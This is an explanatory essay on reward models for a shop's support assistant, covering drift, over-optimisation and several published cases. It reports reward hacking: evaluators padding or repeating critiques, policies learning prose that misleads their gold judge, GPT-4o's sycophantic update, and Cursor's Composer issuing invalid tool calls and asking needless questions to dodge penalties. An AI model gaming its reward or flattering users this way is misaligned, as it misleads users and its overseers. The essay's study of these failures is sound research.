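In the full experiment, the paper reports an average score of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter evaluator with critiques and 61.6% without. But the seven individual scores with critiques average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.8 percentage points rather than 3.2. The evaluator's language also changed, with words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" appearing more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

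A more accurate evaluator doesn't always produce a better policy, so the researchers also trained the same small policy with each version of the evaluator. Four language models, with no human judges, compared the two policies' responses. On average, they preferred the policy trained with the critique-based evaluator 52% of the time and the other policy 39%, with the rest tied. The margin ranged from about 5 to 23 percentage points across the judges. The preferred policy wrote shorter responses, so a bias toward longer responses doesn't explain the result.

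The shop has far fewer than 36,000 critiques. A few hundred from the head of support may be too few to train a generative evaluator, but the shop could still use them to check whether the evaluator reaches the same verdicts as she does, and for the same reasons.

The critique reward was itself open to reward hacking. When the researchers first rewarded recall alone, the evaluator learned to write many criticisms, since a long enough list would cover whatever the human had said. Its reward rose while its accuracy on other tests fell. F1 gives such lists a lower reward because it also counts precision. If the human made two points and the evaluator lists 20 that include both, recall is 100% but precision is 10%, so F1 is only 18%.

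After longer training with F1 and MetaRM, the evaluator learned another way to exploit the reward, by repeating the same critique over and over. Its responses grew very long and the reward for critiques kept rising, while its verdicts got worse. The researchers changed the instructions for matching critiques so that GPT-5 mini first checks for repeated arguments. They could see the problem because they tracked the rewards for verdicts and critiques separately, whereas a single combined score might have kept rising.

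## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the product changes?

A reward model's weights stay fixed after training, but the shop keeps changing. It sells new products, replaces the language model behind its assistant and rewrites its refund rules. Any of these changes can make the reward model less accurate, even if nobody trains the assistant against it.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that changed conditions are a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy. When the policy stops working well, more training can sometimes restore it, but only if the reward model is still accurate enough to guide that training.

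### New inputs, new outputs and new intentions

Suppose the shop, which has always sold bikes and clothes, starts selling sofas. A courier can leave a parcel with a neighbour, but someone has to be at home to receive a sofa, so the customer needs to know what time it will come. "It will arrive on Friday" is therefore a good answer about a parcel but a poor one about a sofa. The reward model gives it a high score for the sofa too, because its labels, though still correct, all come from a year of questions about parcels, in which the right date was usually enough.

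The assistant's replies can change even when the customers' questions stay the same. The old assistant's bad replies were mostly curt, so the reward model could do well by scoring the warmer reply higher. Then the shop switches the assistant to a newer language model, which is warm in every reply but makes different mistakes, such as promising a refund in two days when the policy is ten. The old labels are still correct here too, but warmth no longer helps the reward model tell a good reply from a bad one.

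When the shop changes what it wants, old labels become wrong. Before July, the shop asked customers to return a damaged item before it paid a refund. Since July, it has paid as soon as the customer sends a photo. Suppose 600 old preference pairs favour asking for the return, and developers add 60 new pairs that favour an immediate refund. If nothing in the input distinguishes the old pairs from the new ones, a reward model fitted to all 660 will give the immediate refund only about a 9% chance of being preferred. The shop has to relabel or remove the old pairs, because new pairs will take far too long to outweigh them.

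Developers can avoid some of this by including with every training example the refund policy that applied at the time. The reward model can then learn to prefer replies that follow the policy it is given, and the labels from before July remain correct for the old policy. This works for rules the shop has written down, but it won't help if a new head of support dislikes exclamation marks, or if the current one changes her mind as she reads more replies.

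During the development of Meta's AI characters, for example, emojis became much more common in two successive releases. Nie and colleagues then changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for the next three. This was partly a correction, because the increase was unintended. But an annotator who preferred an emoji-filled reply before the change might have preferred the other reply after it.

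### Four months of reward models at Meta

Nie and colleagues also published the accuracy of four reward models on four batches of preference pairs collected between September and December 2024. They trained each model on all the data available up to its date. The first figure in each table cell is for static chats, where annotators judged replies in existing conversations. The second is for interactive chats, where annotators talked to the character and judged its replies as they went.

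| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| 18 November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| 29 December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

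The September model lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on static chats within a month. On later interactive chats, it did no better than guessing. The December model, trained on newer data, did well on its newest batch and kept its accuracy on the older ones.

The December model scored about as well on the later batches as on the September batch, so the later batches can't simply have been harder or had noisier labels. More data of the old kind would probably not have helped, because the October model was trained on more data than the September model but scored about the same on the November batch (55.7% compared with 55.8%).

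The September model's accuracy fell at once and then stayed roughly level, whereas a slow change in customers' habits should have caused a month-by-month decline. This suggests that each batch had its own features, which might have come from the sampled conversations, the models that wrote the replies, or the annotators. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. Training on several batches may make a model less dependent on the features of any one. The November model scored 61.9% on the December batch, higher than the earlier models scored on their next batch, but this is a single comparison.

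We can't tell from the table which change made the reward model less accurate. Meta released eight versions of its chat model between August 2024 and April 2025, and two of them introduced new ways of generating images, so users' requests and the models' replies were changing at the same time. A change in the standard is a less likely cause, because Nie and colleagues deliberately kept the annotation guidelines consistent and say this is why old and new batches could be combined. But different annotators can apply the same guidelines differently.

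The size of the drop is also uncertain. The table gives no sample sizes, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The drop would look larger than it was if pairs from the same conversation were in both the training and test data. Even so, a shop that tested its reward model in September should not assume the result still holds in October, especially if it has changed the assistant in between.

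### Testing judges on newer models' answers

To measure the effect of new outputs separately, researchers must keep the questions and the standard the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues did this with olympiad-style mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). They collected answers from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising which model wrote each answer.

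The researchers trained three language models as judges, using about 70,000 examples from either the older or the newer group. GPT-4o wrote sample judgements with reasons, and the researchers checked its verdicts against the known answers. A judgement counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives results on problems not seen in training, for judges trained with DPO, a method that contrasts good and bad examples.

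| Judge's training | Answers tested | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 30.8% | 33.8% | 40.8% |
| None | Newer | 27.8% | 29.1% | 38.0% |
| Older answers | Older | 39.4% | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| Older answers | Newer | 33.9% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Older, then newer answers | Newer | 37.2% | 54.8% | 66.1% |
| Newer answers | Newer | 40.9% | 59.2% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues also trained judges to imitate good judgements, and trained others with a combination of imitation and DPO. In all, nine judges were trained on older answers, and all nine were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, and the average drop was about 3.5 points for both groups. Singh and colleagues interpret the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalise, but much of it seems to come from the newer answers being harder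 to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's wrong answers are more convincing. A prompted judge would have the same problem after the shop upgraded its assistant, even though the judge's prompt had not changed.

Better evidence of stale training comes from comparing judges trained on older answers with judges trained on newer ones, testing both on the newer answers. The judge trained on newer answers was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by about four on average. Test difficulty can't explain this gap, because both judges were tested on the same answers. On older answers, training on newer data lowered accuracy by only about one point on average.

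The Mistral judge trained on older answers still got 65.4% of the newer pairs right, compared with 38.0% for the same model without training. A shop that upgrades its assistant therefore shouldn't switch off its reward model just because the training data is old. It should test both the reward model and the prompted judge on the new assistant's replies.

The study doesn't separate a model's age from its strength. Ministral-8B came out a month after Qwen2.5-7B, but the researchers put Ministral in the weaker group. The results therefore apply best to an upgrade that makes the assistant noticeably more capable. Replacing it with an equally capable model that writes in a different style could have a smaller or larger effect. The effect also depends on the subject. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the trained judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers, and training on newer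 answers improved their scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

**Unfamiliar questions.** Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to problems from the training set and on answers to problems the judges had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points, and the largest judge's accuracy usually fell the most. Part of this gap probably comes from memorisation. Each mathematics problem has one correct answer, so a judge trained on the problem may recognise that answer without checking the reasoning. The shop's reward model could similarly memorise that refunds take ten days, which would help with familiar questions about bikes but cause errors if refunds for sofas took longer.

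**Continued training.** Giving an existing judge further training on new answers is usually cheaper than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with the three DPO judges. On newer answers, continued training raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral, and made no difference for Ministral. Judges trained from scratch on newer answers were about four points more accurate than the continued ones in all three cases. These figures contradict the researchers' statement that the advantage of retraining from scratch "largely disappears". They seem to have plotted how much continued training improved the old judge, and then mistaken those small gains for the remaining advantage of a new one.

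The comparison was not quite equal, because continued training made one pass through the newer answers and training from scratch made three. The result also depended on the training settings. With a weaker restraint on how far the judge could move from its earlier version, continued training lowered accuracy on newer answers by 1.7 points for Ministral and 3.0 for Mistral. The study did not train a fresh judge on old and new answers together, which is closer to what Nie and colleagues did. A few extra training steps on recent replies may be worth trying, but the shop can't assume they will bring the reward model up to date.

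### Why more of the old labels don't help

Any reward model is an approximation, and training makes it most accurate for the kinds of replies in its data. When the policy produces other kinds of replies, a different approximation may fit them better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows mathematically that even unlimited labels on the old policy's replies would not generally solve this.

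A toy problem illustrates this. A policy chooses points on a plane, and a very small neural network learns to score them. The network was accurate near the policy's starting point but not further away. As the policy moved, its true reward rose and then fell.

Their remedy is to reuse the old labels and give more weight to pairs that the new policy is likely to write. For replies A and B to the same message, the weight is:

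weight = (new chance of A × new chance of B) / (old chance of A × old chance of B)

If the new assistant is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the two replies in a pair, the pair counts four times as much. Training then gives more weight to the old pairs that most resemble current replies, without any new labels. The developers need to know how likely the old assistant was to write each reply, so they can't use the method on drafts that staff wrote.

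In experiments on summarising text, a larger reward model judged the summaries in place of people. A policy trained in the ordinary way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 71.4% when one reweighted reward model was introduced partway through training and 73.6% when two were. But the method also changes a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. In a single-run comparison, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% under ordinary training to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted reward model raised it only to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to 71.7%.

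The reweighting was also extremely mild. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A pair that had become a million times less likely under the new policy would keep almost 99% of its weight. The mathematics explains well why old labels become less useful, but these experiments are weak evidence that strong reweighting can make them useful again.

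*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during training. The paper reports that the policy learned faster and did better on a separate test. Neither method can handle a new refund policy, because both rely on the old labels still being correct.

### How the assistant shapes its own future data

Collecting fresh feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, because customers can react only to replies that the assistant sends. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates replies that promise a follow-up email. The shop uses the model to choose among drafts and then to train the assistant, and soon nearly every reply contains the promise. Some customers find the emails annoying and click thumbs-down. But the shop has almost no recent replies without the promise to compare, so it can't tell whether customers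 dislike the emails, the delays or the refund decisions.

Useful comparisons become rare when nearly all of the assistant's drafts contain the promise. If half contain it, about 500 of 1,000 random pairs will have one reply with it and one without. If 98% contain it, about 39 pairs will, and if 99.9% do, about two will. The shop may be collecting as many labels as before, but hardly any of them can correct this mistake.

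*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the resulting dilemma. A reward model trained only on a fixed set of old data is likely to misjudge new responses. But if developers keep retraining it on the current policy's responses, the policy determines what the reward model learns from, and errors can build up. Those errors are hard to correct with feedback once the policy stops producing varied responses.

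The loop also changes the inputs, because a conversation includes the assistant's earlier replies. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text their reward model scored, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, which contained emojis written by previous versions. If the shop's old assistant said "We apologise for any inconvenience" throughout its conversations, a new assistant trained to continue those conversations may learn to say it too.

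Recent conversations are still valuable. In an A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared two chat models that differed only in whether their reinforcement learning prompts came from conversations with the latest model or with earlier versions. The recent prompts raised the amount of use among active users by 10.6% and the breadth of use by 1.6%. This shows that old conversations can be a poor guide to current ones, although the test measured the effect on the chat model rather than the reward model's accuracy.

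The shop therefore needs recent messages and a wider range of replies than its assistant would normally write. Staff edits and drafts from other models supply some alternatives. Developers could also ask for a few drafts without the promised email and have the head of support compare them with the usual ones. But she can't judge whether customers would miss the email. The shop would have to leave it out of some real replies to find out.

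### When the vendor changes the judge

A shop that keeps its prompted judge avoids retraining, but it may not control the model behind it. A vendor can update a model without changing its name, or retire a version and make its customers switch to another. Even with the same prompt, the new model may apply "acknowledge the customer's problem" more strictly. Zheng and colleagues warned about this kind of instability in single scores.

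An improved judge can make the assistant appear to get worse. Suppose 75% of live replies deserve to pass. The old judge passes 97% of the good replies and rejects 70% of the bad ones, so it passes 80% of all replies. Its replacement passes 93% of the good replies and rejects 90% of the bad ones. It agrees with the expert on 92% of replies instead of 90%, but it passes only 72% of them. The shop's reported quality falls by eight points, although the assistant hasn't changed. If the vendor has already retired the old version, the shop can't run both judges on the same replies to find out why.

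The change can also affect a reward model that the shop runs on its own machines. If the judge labels new training pairs every month, the labels from before and after the vendor's update may follow different standards. The reward model would then learn a mixture of both standards, depending on how many pairs each version labeled. Recording the judge's exact version and prompt with every label lets developers find the affected pairs and decide which to label again.

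## What happens when a system is optimised against the reward model?

Even if the shop's products and rules stay the same, a reward model can go wrong once the shop uses the model's scores to choose drafts or train the assistant. Every reward model overrates some replies, and a search for high scores will find them. At first the search usually improves the assistant's replies, because most high-scoring replies are good. If it goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the replies get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

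### Choosing the best of six drafts

Suppose the assistant drafts six replies to the father whose son's birthday bike is late, and the shop sends the one the reward model scores highest. The table shows the mark out of ten that the head of support would give each draft, the reward model's error, and the resulting score.

| Draft | Expert's mark | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
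| Brief apology, date | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Long apology for the missed birthday, date | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| Brief apology for the missed birthday, date, plan if Friday slips | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Long stock apology, date | 4 | +2 | 6 |
| Date and plan, no apology | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The errors average zero, so the reward model's average score of 6 is correct. But the highest-scoring draft has an error of +2. The shop sends a reply worth 7, believing it is worth 9, and passes over the one worth 8. Using the scores still helped, since a draft picked at random would be worth 6 on average.

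Picking the highest score favours good replies and lucky errors at the same time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the balance for a simple case, in which the score is the true quality plus an unrelated random error and both follow a normal distribution. For a reply whose score is s points above average:

expected gain in quality = s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

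If quality and error vary equally, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality, so choosing from more drafts always helps.

Quality starts to fall only if the errors are especially large among the highest scores. Suppose one draft in 100 is a page of sympathy that never mentions the parcel. The reward model was trained on few replies like it and scores it above almost any ordinary draft. The next table shows the case where quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary drafts, and a page of sympathy has a quality of −2 and a score of 6.

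| Drafts per message | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | −0.6 |

With ten drafts, about 10% of customers get a page of sympathy, but the benefit of having more ordinary drafts to choose from more than makes up for it. With 100 drafts, 63% of customers get one. The shop probably wouldn't notice the problem from its test set, because 40 random replies would contain no page of sympathy about two times in three.

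Gao and colleagues call the loss from random error "regressional Goodhart" and the failure on unusual replies "extremal Goodhart". Both names come from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reinforcement learning can reach the overrated replies with only a few drafts at a time, because each high score makes similar replies more common.

### The curves fitted in 2022

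To find out how far optimisation can go before quality falls, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of replies, and asking people would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

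They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence. For each reply that the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become since the start of training. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is 0 if training has changed nothing, and 4 if the policy's replies have typically become about 55 times as likely. For best-of-n, it depends only on the number of drafts:

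KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.2 for eight drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the replies at first, and β reflects how much the reward model's failures on unusual replies then reduce that gain.

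The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope is zero. Multiplying it out gives αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at:

d = α / 2β

Putting this back into the formula gives the height of the peak, α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far from the start as the peak. The same method shows that the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. That curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold near the start of training.

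With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 drafts. Eight drafts give a gain of 0.8, so a shop with a reward model like this one would get most of the benefit from a handful of drafts and run little risk of passing the peak. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4, which best-of-n could reach only with about 24 million drafts.

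The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than if they had fitted it afterwards. But the formula predicts an average over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten drafts according to a small reward model was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

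**Reward model size.** Larger reward models had lower values of β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size, and only β had to change.

**Amount of data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Beyond that, more data improved all the models, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data made little difference. Using the 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The shop may need fewer than 2,000, though, because Coman and colleagues, who started with much more capable language models, got useful reward models from 500 pairs.

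**Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, probably because it started out better. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that a larger assistant is about as prone to over-optimisation as a smaller one.

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without it, though this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit that works for one method is a poor guide for the shop in setting the other.

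### What later work found

Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO-type methods, and the policies also got worse after a certain point. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality, and the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these scores well. A best-of-n curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall that both describe. Correcting for reply length didn't reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

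The 2022 study didn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The shop can gain more by optimising further until K reaches log M. Beyond that, more optimisation adds nothing, and may do harm, until the shop has more labels. Because the rule uses the logarithm of M, the achievable gain rises slowly as labels are added. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise the highest achievable gain by about 15%, and going to 100,000 would add another 12%. The rule gives only proportions, so the shop can't use it to calculate a safe KL divergence for its own reward model.

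Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave them up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. This fit held for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy's replies, both of which are simpler than reinforcement learning. The mathematical argument for the rule is less convincing than the fit, because it assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the others'. Under that assumption, labels give no information about replies that nobody has compared, but the purpose of a reward model is to generalise to such replies.

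### Judges that reason before they score

All of these experiments used evaluators that produce a score directly. In their 2026 study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues tested whether an evaluator that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. Their gold judge, an open model called gpt-oss-120b that reasons in text, scored replies from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to give only the score. Others also learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

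The researchers used these judges to train three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 100 when two judges always agree.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
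|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Fell later in training |
| 14 billion, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell later in training |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without copying the gold judge | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

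Agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide to how the judges would perform in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had slightly higher agreement than any other in the table, but the policies trained against it still learned to exploit it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group, also warn in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n or reinforcement learning. A shop that chose its evaluator only by how often it agreed with the expert could easily pick the wrong one.

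Most policies trained with score-only judges eventually earned the judges' maximum score of 9. Larger judges raised the peak of the gold score and delayed its fall, as in the 2022 experiments, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. Policies exploited the judges less when the judges wrote an average of 200 tokens of reasoning before scoring than when they wrote 43, and the best results came from judges that wrote nearly 1,000. At that length, each score would cost the shop several times as much as in the earlier estimate, which assumed 200 tokens.

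The gold scores in these results make reasoning judges look better than they are. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, because the policy had learned a way of writing that misled the gold judge without helping the user. The researchers read more than 100 replies from one policy and found this way of writing in all of them. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe the behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

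The behaviour also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares replies with those of a reference model, the same small Llama policy scored 89.6%, higher than the 85.2% scored by Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. The policy scored only 39.1% on the test's difficult prompts, but another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares replies in pairs, scored 86.2% on them. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the test, so the result depends partly on the starting model. Judges released since then may be harder to mislead, but this study could not test them.

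Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding if policies became capable enough to manipulate the evaluator, which they considered entirely plausible. The 2026 study suggests that even a policy with 8 billion parameters can manipulate its evaluator. It also reveals a weakness in every experiment that uses a model as the gold standard. If the policy learns to mislead that model too, the curve keeps rising and the researchers see no over-optimisation. To find out whether the replies really improved, somebody has to read them or see what happens to the people who receive them.

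### Version 12 of Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues could do the latter, because Meta tests each new version of its AI characters on users. Before a release, the team also calculates a win rate, how often a reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old version's for the same prompt. A win rate of 50% means no preference. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%.

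For version 12, the reward model's win rate on users' conversations was 70.7%, the highest of any release. On internal conversations, from people who test the model for Meta, it was only 43.7%. A seven-day A/B test then compared version 12 with the version already in use. The breadth of engagement rose by only 0.05%, and the depth, the amount of use among people who used the characters, fell by 2.9%. The previous release had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

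Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies the reward model couldn't score reliably. The gap between the two win rates supports this. If version 12 had been much better, the internal win rate should also have risen, or at least stayed above 50%. According to a caption in their report, the two win rates come from reward models trained on the two kinds of conversation. If so, the internal model was also a partly independent check, and its result correctly pointed to a problem before the release.

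Emojis are a less convincing explanation, because they had already become more common in version 11, one of the most successful releases.

After this failure, the team decided to keep win rates below 65% and to aim for 60%. (Elsewhere, the report gives the limit as 70%.) Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, and engagement rose again. Nie and colleagues say this validates the more cautious approach, but the evidence is thin. All four releases between the public launch and version 12 had also raised engagement without the rule, so three more successes are not surprising. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time. And a single failure, at 70.7%, is not enough to tell whether the limit should be 65% or 68%.

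The number also depends on Meta's own reward models and on how much its releases differ from one another. A large improvement would also have a high win rate, and the rule would block it. The rule also doesn't limit how much a policy can change over several releases. If one unchanged reward model scored eight successive versions, and each beat the last 60% of the time, the eighth would beat the starting version about 96% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Nie and colleagues retrain their reward models on new labels between releases, so a team that copied the ceiling without the retraining would have much less protection. Comparing win rates on two different sources of conversations is a more useful practice to copy, because a large gap is suspicious whatever the exact numbers are.

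### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened.

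The shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out in the week of the withdrawal. It attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the changes in the update. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

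Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The A/B tests counted thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, among other things, and the model had just been trained to earn better ratings. Han and colleagues' test of Love reactions at Meta had the same weakness. A higher rating in such a test shows that the training worked as intended, but it can't show that the ratings measured the right thing.

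Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. They were mostly concerned about changes in its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

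OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback early. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. That may help if OpenAI can measure satisfaction by more than continued use.

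The accounts are valuable because companies rarely explain a failed release in this much detail, but they are weak evidence about the exact cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback probably amplified the problem. It did not publish the weight on the new signal or a comparison between versions trained with and without it. Meta did vary the weight in its experiment with Love reactions, which produced a chatbot that kept saying "bye", and this result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

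The case also illustrates the gap between the labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this gap, but their 2022 curves measure only the difference between a reward model and the source of its labels. If people tend to click thumbs-up when flattered, a perfect model of thumbs-ups would reward flattery. Collecting ten times as many clicks, or training a larger reward model, would then make the assistant flatter people more reliably.

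### Cursor's coding assistant

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, trains the assistant's model, Composer, almost continuously on its users' behaviour. The company releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs tests to catch any obvious decline, and releases the result. A full cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from almost exactly the model being trained, which avoids much of the problem of old labels.

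In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits in their code and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the delay fell by 10.3%. Retained edits are a better measure than thumbs-ups, because a programmer who keeps a change has usually had some chance to see whether it works. But the gains are small enough that missing details matter. The post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it's unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

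Composer also learned to exploit the rewards in two ways. The first involved tool calls, which Composer must issue in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example has no effect on training, much like a reward of 0.

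| | Chance of success | Average reward for trying | Invalid call, discarded | Invalid call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard task | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Trying is always the better choice on the easy task, but on the hard one an invalid call is better as long as the developers discard it. Cursor fixed this by keeping examples with invalid calls and treating them as failures, which makes trying the better choice on both tasks.

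In the other exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower its reward but a question could not. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made questions less attractive as they became more common. The share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply, but the team noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stop it.

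Meta's character team had the opposite problem, because its model of thumbs-ups scored clarifying questions too low. Whether user feedback favours or discourages questions depends on which events earn a reward and how the absence of an event is treated.

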